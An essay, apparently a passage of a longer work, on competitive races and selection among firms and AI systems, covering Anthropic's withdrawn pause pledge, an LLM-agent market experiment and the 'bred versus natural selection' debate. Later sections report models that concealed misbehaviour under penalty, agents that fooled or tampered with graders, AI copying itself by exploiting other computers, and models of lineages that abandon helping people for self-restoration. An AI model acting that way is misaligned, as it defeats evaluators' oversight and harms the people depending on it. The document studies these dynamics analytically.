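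The figures in El and Zou's abstract make the trade-off look neater than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different kinds of training. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language. The percentages for harmful content are also relative increases, mostly from a low base.

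The experiment also leaves out the pressure to match a rival that creates a trap. No company saw that a competitor's model had become less truthful and felt it had to follow. El and Zou trained the models themselves, and could have stopped or penalised false claims at any point. They found that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest even when nobody asks for that. A company in a real market might find the same thing, fix it, and see whether it lost any sales.

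### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to be careful whatever its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy described levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

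Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause follow the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company further argues that if one developer paused and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In the original game, a company that is careful alone gets a payoff of 0 and its rival gets 4.

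A company that had simply grown tired of its promise would give much the same explanation, but there is some evidence that Anthropic did not make up the reason afterwards. An Anthropic employee points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always said the company might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. That makes the explanation more believable, but it also means the company had never bound itself as tightly as many people thought.

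No one forced Anthropic to change the policy either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. They could have voted to keep the promise and accepted the consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July, so the company had no difficulty changing its own rules. Kaplan also told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, which assumes that the company could stop.

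Anthropic replaced the old promise with one to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only under certain conditions, one of which was a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can take more precautions the further it is ahead. If every company promised only to match the others, they could all keep their word while being reckless. A promise to surpass could raise standards, provided that more than one company made it and each could see what the others were doing.

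### Whether a few companies could stop

Only a few companies are building the most advanced AI systems, and their leaders are well known. The people who could end this race could meet to discuss it, whereas millions of early farmers could hardly have met to discuss the future of agriculture. It therefore seems odd to say that the race has escaped human control. Each company decides every year whether to continue, and Anthropic's board made that decision by a vote.

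But each of them controls only one company's part in the race. If Anthropic stopped training models, Google DeepMind could continue, and its leaders might think it even more important to win. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both companies had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow development without help from regulators. They have an interest in saying so, since it excuses them from trying, but they may be right that one company's withdrawal wouldn't stop the others.

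It might still do some good. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what happens if a team drops out, but we can calculate it from their formulas. Suppose five teams don't know anyone's capability, with *μ* at 2 and enmity at one half. If all five stay in, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent and each team's expected payoff is 0.48. If one leaves and the others know it, the remaining four have no reason to cut corners and the risk falls to zero. The team that left gets 0.5, because its enmity is only moderate and another team's AI is certain to work. It therefore does better by leaving, but each team that stays gets 0.625, so every team would prefer that another one left.

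The calculation doesn't settle what a real company should do. With an enmity of 1, a team that left would get nothing, so it would rather stay in and risk a disaster. The model also assumes that all the teams would choose the same level of safety in the same position. Anthropic's argument was that the company that stopped would be one of the more careful ones, which would leave the others to set the pace. If so, its leaving could make the race more dangerous, even with fewer companies in it. Checking this would require knowing how the others would behave without it, and a company is not the best judge of whether it is more careful than its rivals.

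So a company's leaders can be free to stop racing without being able to make the others stop. To say that nobody controls the race, one would also have to show that the companies couldn't stop together. They might agree to stop if each could check that the others complied. Or a government could impose a penalty that cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2. Careful companies would then have no reason to start racing as long as they expected the others to be careful, but a company beyond that government's reach could still get the full 4.

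## How selection changes a population without anyone choosing

In a race, each party acts on what it expects the others to do. Selection can produce the same result in a population without any such expectations. If careless companies grow faster than careful ones, their industry becomes more careless, even if no manager ever thinks about a competitor. This affects how the process can be stopped. A believable promise may lead two companies that distrust each other to slow down, but it has no effect if the companies weren't reacting to each other.

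### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: variation, unequal success in propagating, and heredity. As long as all three hold, the population will change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), says Lewontin's summary of the theory is perhaps the most commonly cited.

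The conditions for selection include neither genes nor scarcity, though people associate both with evolution. Selection can act on a habit that children pick up from their parents. And if two strains of bacteria both have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up more and more of the culture.

Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues produced selection among molecules. They mixed RNA, which can carry genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it and the materials for making more. Copying errors produced new variants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. When the chemical was present, the resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. If the materials had lasted an hour, the ratio of resistant to original molecules would have grown more than 40,000-fold. Without the chemical,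 both doubled every minute, so whoever decided whether to add it also decided whether the resistant variant would outgrow the original.

Selection can work at several levels at once, and in opposite directions. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle inside the cell spreads at the expense of the normal kind, but a mould that contains only mutant particles dies. Similarly, a dishonest sales technique could spread within a company because staff who use it win promotion and train the next recruits, even though companies full of such staff lose their customers.

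In principle, the conditions for selection apply to anything from molecules to ecosystems. But Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists widely accepted selection among units other than individual organisms with almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution is sensible with firms, since an industry could become more careless either through selection or because its managers changed their minds.

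### Ninety cautious firms and ten incautious ones

Suppose an industry has 90 cautious firms and 10 incautious ones. No firm ever closes or changes its habits. The incautious firms spend less on safety and use the savings to set up new firms that they run the same way, so their number grows by 5 per cent a period. The cautious firms have nothing left over for expansion, so their number stays at 90.

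If cautious firms grow at rate *c* per period and incautious firms at rate *i*, the ratio of incautious to cautious firms after *t* periods is the starting ratio multiplied by ((1 + *i*)/(1 + *c*))ᵗ. Here the ratio starts at 10/90, or one ninth, and rises by 5 per cent a period. The two types are equally common when 1.05ᵗ = 9, so *t* = ln 9 / ln 1.05, or about 45 periods.

| Period | Cautious firms | Incautious firms | Incautious share |
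|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 15 | 90 | 21 | 19% |
| 30 | 90 | 43 | 32% |
| 45 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 90 | 90 | 807 | 90% |

All of the original cautious firms are still in business at period 90 and are as cautious as ever, so interviewing their managers would not explain why the industry had become careless. Whether the firms together still control the industry depends on what they could agree to do about the carelessness.

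The cautious firms can prosper and still become a small minority. If they grew by 4 per cent a period, the incautious firms would take about 230 periods to catch up instead of 45. A small advantage is enough if it lasts, but over 230 periods a new law or technology might well give the advantage to the cautious firms.

A strategy can also lose its advantage as it spreads. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes a 1990 tournament in which 30 computer programs traded in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers both call out prices and a deal takes place when a bid meets an offer. The winning program, entered by Todd Kaplan, waited while others haggled, then jumped in when their prices came close. The researchers later let the more profitable programs multiply. Kaplan's program spread until most of the traders were waiting for someone else to haggle.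 The market then worked badly, and the programs' shares of the population rose and fell in a cycle. With fixed growth rates, Kaplan's program would have taken over permanently.

### Firms that succeed without knowing why

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists could make predictions without assuming, as they usually did, that firms choose whatever will bring them the most profit. He reasoned that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever they were trying to do. He rejected the usual assumption because any decision could turn out in many different ways when the future is uncertain, so firms can't choose the most profitable one.

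Alchian imagines thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and an observer who knows which one can predict that before long the only travellers still moving will be on it. They were lucky, though they may look wise. If the petrol then moves to another road, the drivers stranded there start up again and those on the first road run out, so the traffic shifts although no driver has changed route. Alchian says of the travellers that "the environment has adopted them", although it would be easy to conclude that they had adapted to their surroundings.

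He applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. The researcher might wrongly conclude that wages don't affect employment. Firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers for its capital.

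Such a process doesn't have to produce good firms. A firm only needs to do better than its actual rivals, and as Alchian puts it, "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." Long survival doesn't prove skill either. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Some century-old firms may have survived through the same kind of luck.

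According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists hail Alchian's paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the idea that firms maximize profits. The mainstream reading goes further than Alchian did, because he pointed out that the market can select only from what firms have tried, which may not include the best course of action.

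Alchian removed all foresight from his example to see how much would be left, then put some back because he didn't think that real firms act at random. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and sometimes copy badly and find something better by accident. In his analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and making a profit to natural selection.

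Heredity is the weakest part of the analogy. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian hadn't explained how successful behaviour persists or how other firms acquire it. If a firm doesn't know why it is making money, its imitators may copy irrelevant features and miss what made it profitable. The 10 incautious firms in the earlier example take over only because every new firm inherits their habits exactly. If new firms chose their habits by tossing a coin, the industry would drift towards an even mix whichever type was more profitable.

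### Traders who bid at random

Alchian's travellers were imaginary, but Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders*, put traders with almost no aims into a working market. The experiment grew out of a course Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University, as he recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023). His students had traded in a double auction by hand and then written programs to trade for them, and they wanted him to enter a program too. The one he wrote with Dan Gode had a single line of code. As a seller, it asked for a random price between the item's cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and the item's value to the buyer. The program had no memory and did not learn, but it never proposed a trade that would lose money.

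If an item is worth $100 to a buyer and costs a seller $60, a trade between them creates a gain of $40, whatever price they agree on. The efficiency of a market is the total gain its traders achieve, as a share of the largest total possible. Twelve copies of the random program, six buying and six selling, reached an efficiency of about 99 per cent, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder thought there must be a bug and spent months looking for it.

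Gode and Sunder repeated the comparison in five markets with different costs and values. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* records efficiency of between 97.1 and 99.9 per cent for the random traders and between 90.2 and 100 per cent for people. When Gode and Sunder let the random traders make losses, efficiency fell to between 48.8 and 90 per cent.

The random traders do well because a buyer who values the item highly picks his bid from a wider range, so he tends to bid more and trade early. A seller with low costs tends to trade early for the same reason. The traders left at the end are mostly buyers who don't want the item much and sellers with high costs, and they can't trade with each other without a loss. So the buyers who value the item most and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade, although no one is trying to arrange it.

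Gode and Sunder credited the rules of the market with this result. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that the crucial rule, the refusal to make a loss, belongs to the trader rather than the market. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than he has, but it can't stop him from bidding more than an item is worth to him, because it has no information about that value. A trader who refuses losses already has an aim. Sunder now describes the refusal as a weak form of individual rationality, though he adds that it is hard to tell apart from the constraints a market imposes. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, likewise finds that the traders are more rational than people had believed, since they act to improve their own position even though they don't look for the best deal.

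The evidence about prices is weaker than the evidence about efficiency. Gode and Sunder said that prices moved towards the level economic theory predicts. But Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices in a typical trading period varied about five times as much among random traders as among people (standard deviations of 8.53 and 1.70). *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that the random traders also shared out the gains less well than people did.

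But the rules matter, even for human traders. Gjerstad and Shachat recount that in 1948 Edward Chamberlin had people meet at random and bargain in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders missed part of the possible gain. In 1962 Vernon Smith had traders announce their bids and offers publicly, and they soon came close to the maximum gain. In both experiments, people wanted a good deal for themselves, and nobody was trying to make the market efficient.

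Gode and Sunder's result supports the general point that someone who knows what the parties want may still know little about what they will collectively produce. It isn't an example of selection, since the same twelve traders stayed in the market throughout and no successful trader was copied.

### An experiment with language models

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up Lewontin's three conditions in a population of AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In every round they all got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

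Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, there was no fine, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and Pilgrim and colleagues replaced it. To make the replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite its prompt "with variation". They didn't ask the model for a better prompt or tell it what had made the old one successful.

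The experiment also included a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. Each round removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Each of the three conditions ran ten times, and every agent answered every question it was given.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
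| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

No agent learned anything during these runs. Nobody told the agents about the payments or the bankruptcies, and they had no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback on their answers. The populations changed because some prompts disappeared and others left descendants. When Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for mistakes, later prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". When they charged for tokens, later prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

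This happened quickly because the average agent lost money from the start. With fines, an agent breaks even if it gets 80 per cent of its answers right. At the initial accuracy of 37 per cent, it loses an average of 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. With token charges, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens a round, and at the initial average of 309 it also lasts about five rounds. By the end of the experiment, the average in that market had fallen to 160 tokens a round, but the average agent was still losing 60 units a round.

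In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This didn't happen in any of the neutral runs, which ended with descendants of between six and seven founders on average.

### Traits that change together

The agents in the token market became much worse at arithmetic, although nobody charged them for correct answers. A language model usually has to write out the steps of a long multiplication to get it right, and each step uses tokens. Agents that wrote less were therefore wrong more often. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

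Biologists call such characteristics *correlated traits*. If tall people also tend to have large feet, a basketball league that recruits only for height will end up with a larger average shoe size. The correlation between accuracy and tokens was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the way the model works and not from the payments. Selection for short answers therefore also made wrong answers more common.

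This makes it hard to predict what an incentive will do. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this correlation, but a company that rewards its agents for speed or low cost may not know what else it is selecting for.

### Why the neutral condition matters

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent under selection, but it also rose from 38 to 67 per cent in the neutral condition, where agents were removed and copied at random, so selection does not explain the whole of the first rise. A language model that rewrites a prompt may tend to make it longer and more careful, and the descendants of each copy would then inherit those changes. This bias in the variation itself could change a population even if every prompt were equally successful.

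The rise in the neutral condition wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the twelve tests that Pilgrim and colleagues carried out (*p* = 0.117). The uncorrected *p*-value was 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With only ten runs, a rise of this size could plausibly be chance, but that doesn't show that the bias was zero, and they don't claim that it was.

It is therefore safer to compare the final rounds. Accuracy was 94 per cent with fines and 67 per cent in the neutral condition, a significant difference but less than half the rise from the first round. This may understate the effect of selection, because the neutral runs replaced more agents than the runs with fines did, which gave any bias in the rewriting more chances to build up. In the token market, accuracy ended at 10 per cent, 57 points below the neutral condition, so selection was probably working against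 the bias there. The agents that faced fines ended up using more tokens than the neutral ones, 443 against 383, but that difference could be due to chance rather than selection.

### Who wrote the rules

Pilgrim and colleagues describe their result as an optimization process that operates above the level of the individual agent. That description fits how little the agents could do about it. They couldn't have redirected a process they didn't know existed, and making any one of them more honest or better at planning would have done little to change which prompts survived.

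But the experimenters exercised control through the payments they set, without telling any agent how to behave. They could have stopped the collapse in accuracy halfway through a run by fining wrong answers, so the experiment isn't an example of a process that nobody controls. They acknowledge that their setup resembles an evolutionary algorithm, a method programmers use to improve a design by repeatedly copying and varying the best versions.

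The experiment would have come closer to a situation nobody controls if the payments had come from thousands of separate customers who all bought the cheapest answers and never checked them. No single customer could then have changed which agents survived by paying more for a correct answer. But the customers might still have been able to set up a shared testing service, or a regulator might have required one. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do worse where somebody verifies the work, but they note that in some fields people can't verify it or don't bother.

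The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the agents never traded or communicated with each other. It shows that selection can change a population of AI agents very quickly when someone arranges for Lewontin's conditions to hold, but not whether AI systems outside the laboratory meet those conditions. A company that ran thousands of agents, paid for their tokens and copied the cheapest would be in much the same position as the experimenters. It could change the direction of selection at any time, provided it checked the agents' answers and noticed they were wrong.

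## Whether AI systems are naturally selected or bred

A farmer who wants gentle cattle can keep the calves of her gentlest cows and sell the rest. If she later wants more milk instead, she can keep different calves, so she has some control over how the herd changes. Gazelles became fast because predators caught the slow ones, and nobody could decide that they were fast enough.

Lewontin's conditions for selection hold for both animals, so we can't use them to determine whether anybody is in control. That depends on whether somebody chooses which individuals reproduce. With AI systems the answer isn't obvious, because people make the choices, but often under pressure from competitors.

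### The case that AI is under natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made an early case that natural selection applies to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) explains in *The Selfish Machine*, the argument begins with the three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, as GPT, Claude and Gemini do. New versions descend from old ones, as GPT-3 did from GPT-2. And the systems of the most successful companies continue while others fall behind. Hendrycks also argues that competition will push companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI and to adopt the most effective agents. He expects those agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

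The three conditions show only that AI systems will change. To predict that they will become deceptive, one also has to assume that deceptive agents are better at the jobs people choose them for. This is plausible for an agent that negotiates contracts, since a bluff can save money, but less so for one that keeps its owner's accounts.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels ask under what conditions AI systems could evolve and how people could govern them. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting it up. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such worlds have produced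 parasites, deception and arms races, as Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. These worlds run inside closed computer systems, so they don't show that the same is happening to commercial AI.

Müller and colleagues argue that some current research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The process can also improve the agents' ability to write new versions. Such evolution could be much faster than biological evolution. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in Hungary, AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

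They also argue that people who breed AI systems could lose control of them by successfully producing the trait they want. People have bred animals for traits such as coat colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect people's control over them. But people will probably select AI systems for intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent.

### Dogs, airlines and chess computers

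Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had replied to Hendrycks in an academic paper, *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025). They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too, and most dogs are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive ones have puppies. They argue that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, while selection by people with foresight produces whatever those people want.

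In biology, domestication means human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Boudry thinks AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decide which models to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by itself. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

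He doesn't think fierce competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. A government at war also wouldn't want a weapon that might turn on its makers.

The airline example works because everyone hears about a crash. Passengers would have less influence over a danger they couldn't see. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents became worse at arithmetic when longer answers cost more money and mistakes cost nothing. Customers can breed for honesty or safety only if they can recognise it and are willing to pay for it.

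Boudry responds to the claim that more intelligent systems will be harder to control by pointing to chess computers, which programmers have been selecting for strength for decades. They now far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. But even without that desire, an agent that can write code and use a company's servers has many more ways to cause trouble than a chess program, which can only move pieces on a board.

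### Judging by behaviour

Boudry published a condensed version of his argument as a comment in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where *Evolvable AI* had appeared. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues say that even breeding under human control can go wrong. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, evaluators will have to judge them by their behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

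A dog breeder has an advantage over someone who evaluates AI, because AI systems sometimes hide their faults from evaluators in a way that a bad-tempered dog at a show does not. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models went on misbehaving but concealed it. The paper also mentions a 2026 test at OpenAI with roughly 1,200 agents, in which much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

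If some systems can fool the evaluators, a stricter breeder may get worse results. Lo and Zhao calculate an example with four kinds of AI system. Helpers lose 10 per cent of their growth by really helping people. Fakers lose 15 per cent by working to look helpful, and escapers lose 20 per cent by copying themselves where nobody can penalize them. The rest are openly self-directed and lose nothing unless they are penalized. Evaluators misjudge helpers and openly self-directed systems a tenth of the time, but fakers always pass. Helpers grow fastest only if the penalty for failing is between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth. With a lighter penalty, the openly self-directed systems grow fastest. With a penalty of 90 per cent, fakers keep 85 per cent of their growth and helpers keep only 82, because evaluators sometimes penalize helpers by mistake.

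Breeders also have to keep selecting for the traits they want. Suppose people stop favouring helpful AI systems, and a type that always helps loses 5 per cent of its numbers, relative to a type that never helps, in each cycle of training and release. After 50 cycles without any general failure, its relative numbers will have fallen to about 8 per cent of their starting level. The review *Getting Back to Nature* describes how farm animals and crops have also escaped human control and gone feral, sometimes to people's great frustration.

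Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have done so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but think it could lead to an ecosystem with no breeder. Boudry also finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects the outcome to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to eliminate such systems would leave the ones hardest to eliminate, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

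The two sides mostly agree about what would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues argue that a possible collapse of society justifies regulation before the danger is certain. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine that was saving lives. Neither argument addresses how close AI is to evolving without a breeder. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators need a repeatable way to measure when a group of AI agents can evolve enough to require special controls.

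### Whether AI needs to want anything

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives another reason to doubt that AI systems will compete with people. He defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to living things' need to keep themselves alive. An organism dies if it stops taking in food and repairing itself. Organisms that did this badly left no descendants, and the survivors inherited preferences that help them avoid mistakes. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter tastes will spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it.

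Language models have no comparable history. They produce text for people, and their goals come from users' requests. Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or acquire resources, although they absorb many human values from their training text.

If he is right, a language model is unlikely to seize control for itself, but that doesn't mean anyone else is in control. A population can change direction even if its members have no preferences about it. Boudry notes that a virus can do a great deal of damage without wanting to kill anyone. Heylighen's account also leaves open what would happen if AI systems began to reproduce without supervision. Those that were better at keeping themselves going would then leave more copies, which is how he thinks animals came to have values.

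### Thousands of breeders

Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and many companies build it. Anyone can copy and modify a model that its developer has published for download. Müller and colleagues say that when users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, the result looks more like ecology than farming. A developer may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then pick the versions that hold people's attention longest, and a criminal may pick those best at breaking into computers.

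Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless decisions by thousands of people, many of whom had no plan for the breed. He compares AI systems that people select for harmful purposes to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. In both cases, he says, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He adds that because breeders have different tastes, AI systems are less likely to all develop the same dangerous trait.

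This is a good objection to the idea that human choices must amount to natural selection once enough people are making them. But people can choose every individual and still have no control over the population. Suppose a thousand companies use AI agents to buy supplies, and each keeps copying the agent that gets it the lowest prices. Agents that bluff about rival offers do well, so bluffing spreads. Suppliers then stop believing anyone, and the savings disappear. The companies all selected for lower prices, but they end up worse off because they now have to pay for checks that nobody needed before.

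A tobacco company that wants more smokers and gets them has intended the result. In the market for supplies, the companies' intentions explain all their choices, but no company intended the result. Whether they still have control depends on whether they could identify the agents that bluff and agree to stop copying them.

Having many breeders doesn't guarantee variety either. Dogs became so different because some owners wanted help with sheep and others wanted company, but companies in different businesses may all want agents that cost less than their rivals'. If so, the number of breeders matters less than their shared standard. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want to put AI reproduction under centralized human control. That would create a single breeder, but not everyone would necessarily share its preferences.

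### A model in which helping people pays

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to find out when selection would have this effect. They divide AI systems into lineages, such as the copies of one company's model, which run on the same software and often on the same hardware. Each copy either helps people or puts all its resources into producing more copies. Helping uses a fraction *c* of those resources. Lineages differ in the share of their copies that help, and new copies inherit their lineage's tendency to help.

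If AI systems make people healthier or richer, people may be able to support more AI of every kind. But this benefits lineages whether or not they help, and only the helpful ones use resources to help. Without some further advantage, the helpful lineages would gradually become a smaller share of AI systems.

They can gain that advantage from failures. Because the copies in a lineage have so much in common, a single fault may stop them all at once. Suppose this happens with probability *p* in each generation, or cycle of training and release. The copies then need people to restore them, and people may choose the ones that helped.

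In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures occur in 5 per cent of generations. A copy normally leaves 2 successors, but helping reduces this by 10 per cent, to 1.8. After a failure, people restore every copy that helped and no others, and each restored copy leaves one successor. The table shows the results over 20 generations that include one failure.

| Share of copies that help | Successors per copy, normal generation | Successors per copy, after a failure | Growth over 20 generations |
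|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | Extinct |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 99,000-fold |
| All | 1.8 | 1.0 | 71,000-fold |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until its first failure, which destroys it. The one that always helps survives the failure intact but gives up more growth than this protection is worth. With these numbers, a lineage does best if half its copies help. Their help works like insurance, whether or not any copy knows this.

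### The two thresholds

People may restore the wrong copies, and a lineage may learn to restore itself. Let *s* be the probability that people restore a helpful copy and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore a self-directed one, so that *s* = ½ means they don't distinguish between the two. Let *h* be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. The share of helpful copies that makes a lineage grow fastest is then

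*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what a lineage can get without paying for it, either because people restore self-directed copies by mistake or because the lineage doesn't need people.

Even if AI systems can't restore themselves, selection favours helpfulness only when people's accuracy, *s*, is above a threshold, which is about 74 per cent in the example. Even if people never make a mistake, a lineage in the example stops helping once its own capacity reaches about 53 per cent of people's. If failures occurred in only 2 per cent of generations, the accuracy threshold would rise to about 86 per cent and the limit on self-reliance would fall to 20 per cent. In this model, AI systems therefore have less reason to help when the technology is more reliable.

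A lineage can cross the second threshold by putting resources into its own backups. Once backups protect it with fewer resources than helping people does, selection favours switching completely from helping people to making backups. A lineage can also cross the threshold without any new technology, if the number of AI systems grows faster than people's capacity to restore them. People can then do less for each copy, so the lineage's own capacity matters relatively more.

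People can also reward helpful systems in normal times. If the extra reward a helpful copy can expect outweighs what it loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. This is close to the world Boudry describes, in which customers pay for AI that does what they want. The insurance matters when customers don't pay enough to make up for the loss.

Lo and Zhao have no field data. They say that the important quantities are hard to estimate and that the thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also assume that copies in the same lineage act independently, but copies of one model may well behave alike. If all the copies did the same thing in each generation, a mixture of helping and not helping would no longer protect the lineage, which would usually do best by always helping or never helping. Even if people could identify the right systems to restore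 after a failure, they might not restore them, because a company may choose whatever earns it the most money.

### Who pays for the checking

Finding out which systems helped takes time and money. Lo and Zhao therefore divide people into those who check before restoring an AI system and those who restore systems without checking. When enough people check, AI systems become more helpful. If everybody benefits equally, checking is a *public good*, which people can enjoy without contributing. The people who check always do a little worse than those who don't, so in the model their share of the population shrinks to nothing and the systems stop helping.

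With the numbers in the earlier example, just under half the population has to check before selection favours any helpfulness, even if the people who check never make a mistake. Below that level, someone who starts checking bears the burden and gets nothing back. If checkers also receive some extra benefit of their own, checking can survive and spread, but only once enough people check for that benefit to outweigh the burden.

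Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait that affects how fast people multiply, so it spreads or disappears over generations. Real people can change their minds much faster, and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. Lo and Zhao acknowledge leaving out such institutions. Their argument applies more directly to competing companies, because a company that pays for careful evaluation may lose business to one that relies on someone else's.

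Selection may also favour AI systems that give people some help, but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which a larger human population could do more to restore AI systems that had failed, which made helping people more worthwhile for the systems. AI systems could also restore themselves, and did more harm as they became more numerous. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, the systems became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. All the runs began in the same state and differed only in when the failures happened. In one run, AI systems failed five times during the first human generation, which slowed their growth, and humanity flourished. In another, they failed only once, and the human population fell towards zero.

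## Processes that run the same way whoever takes part

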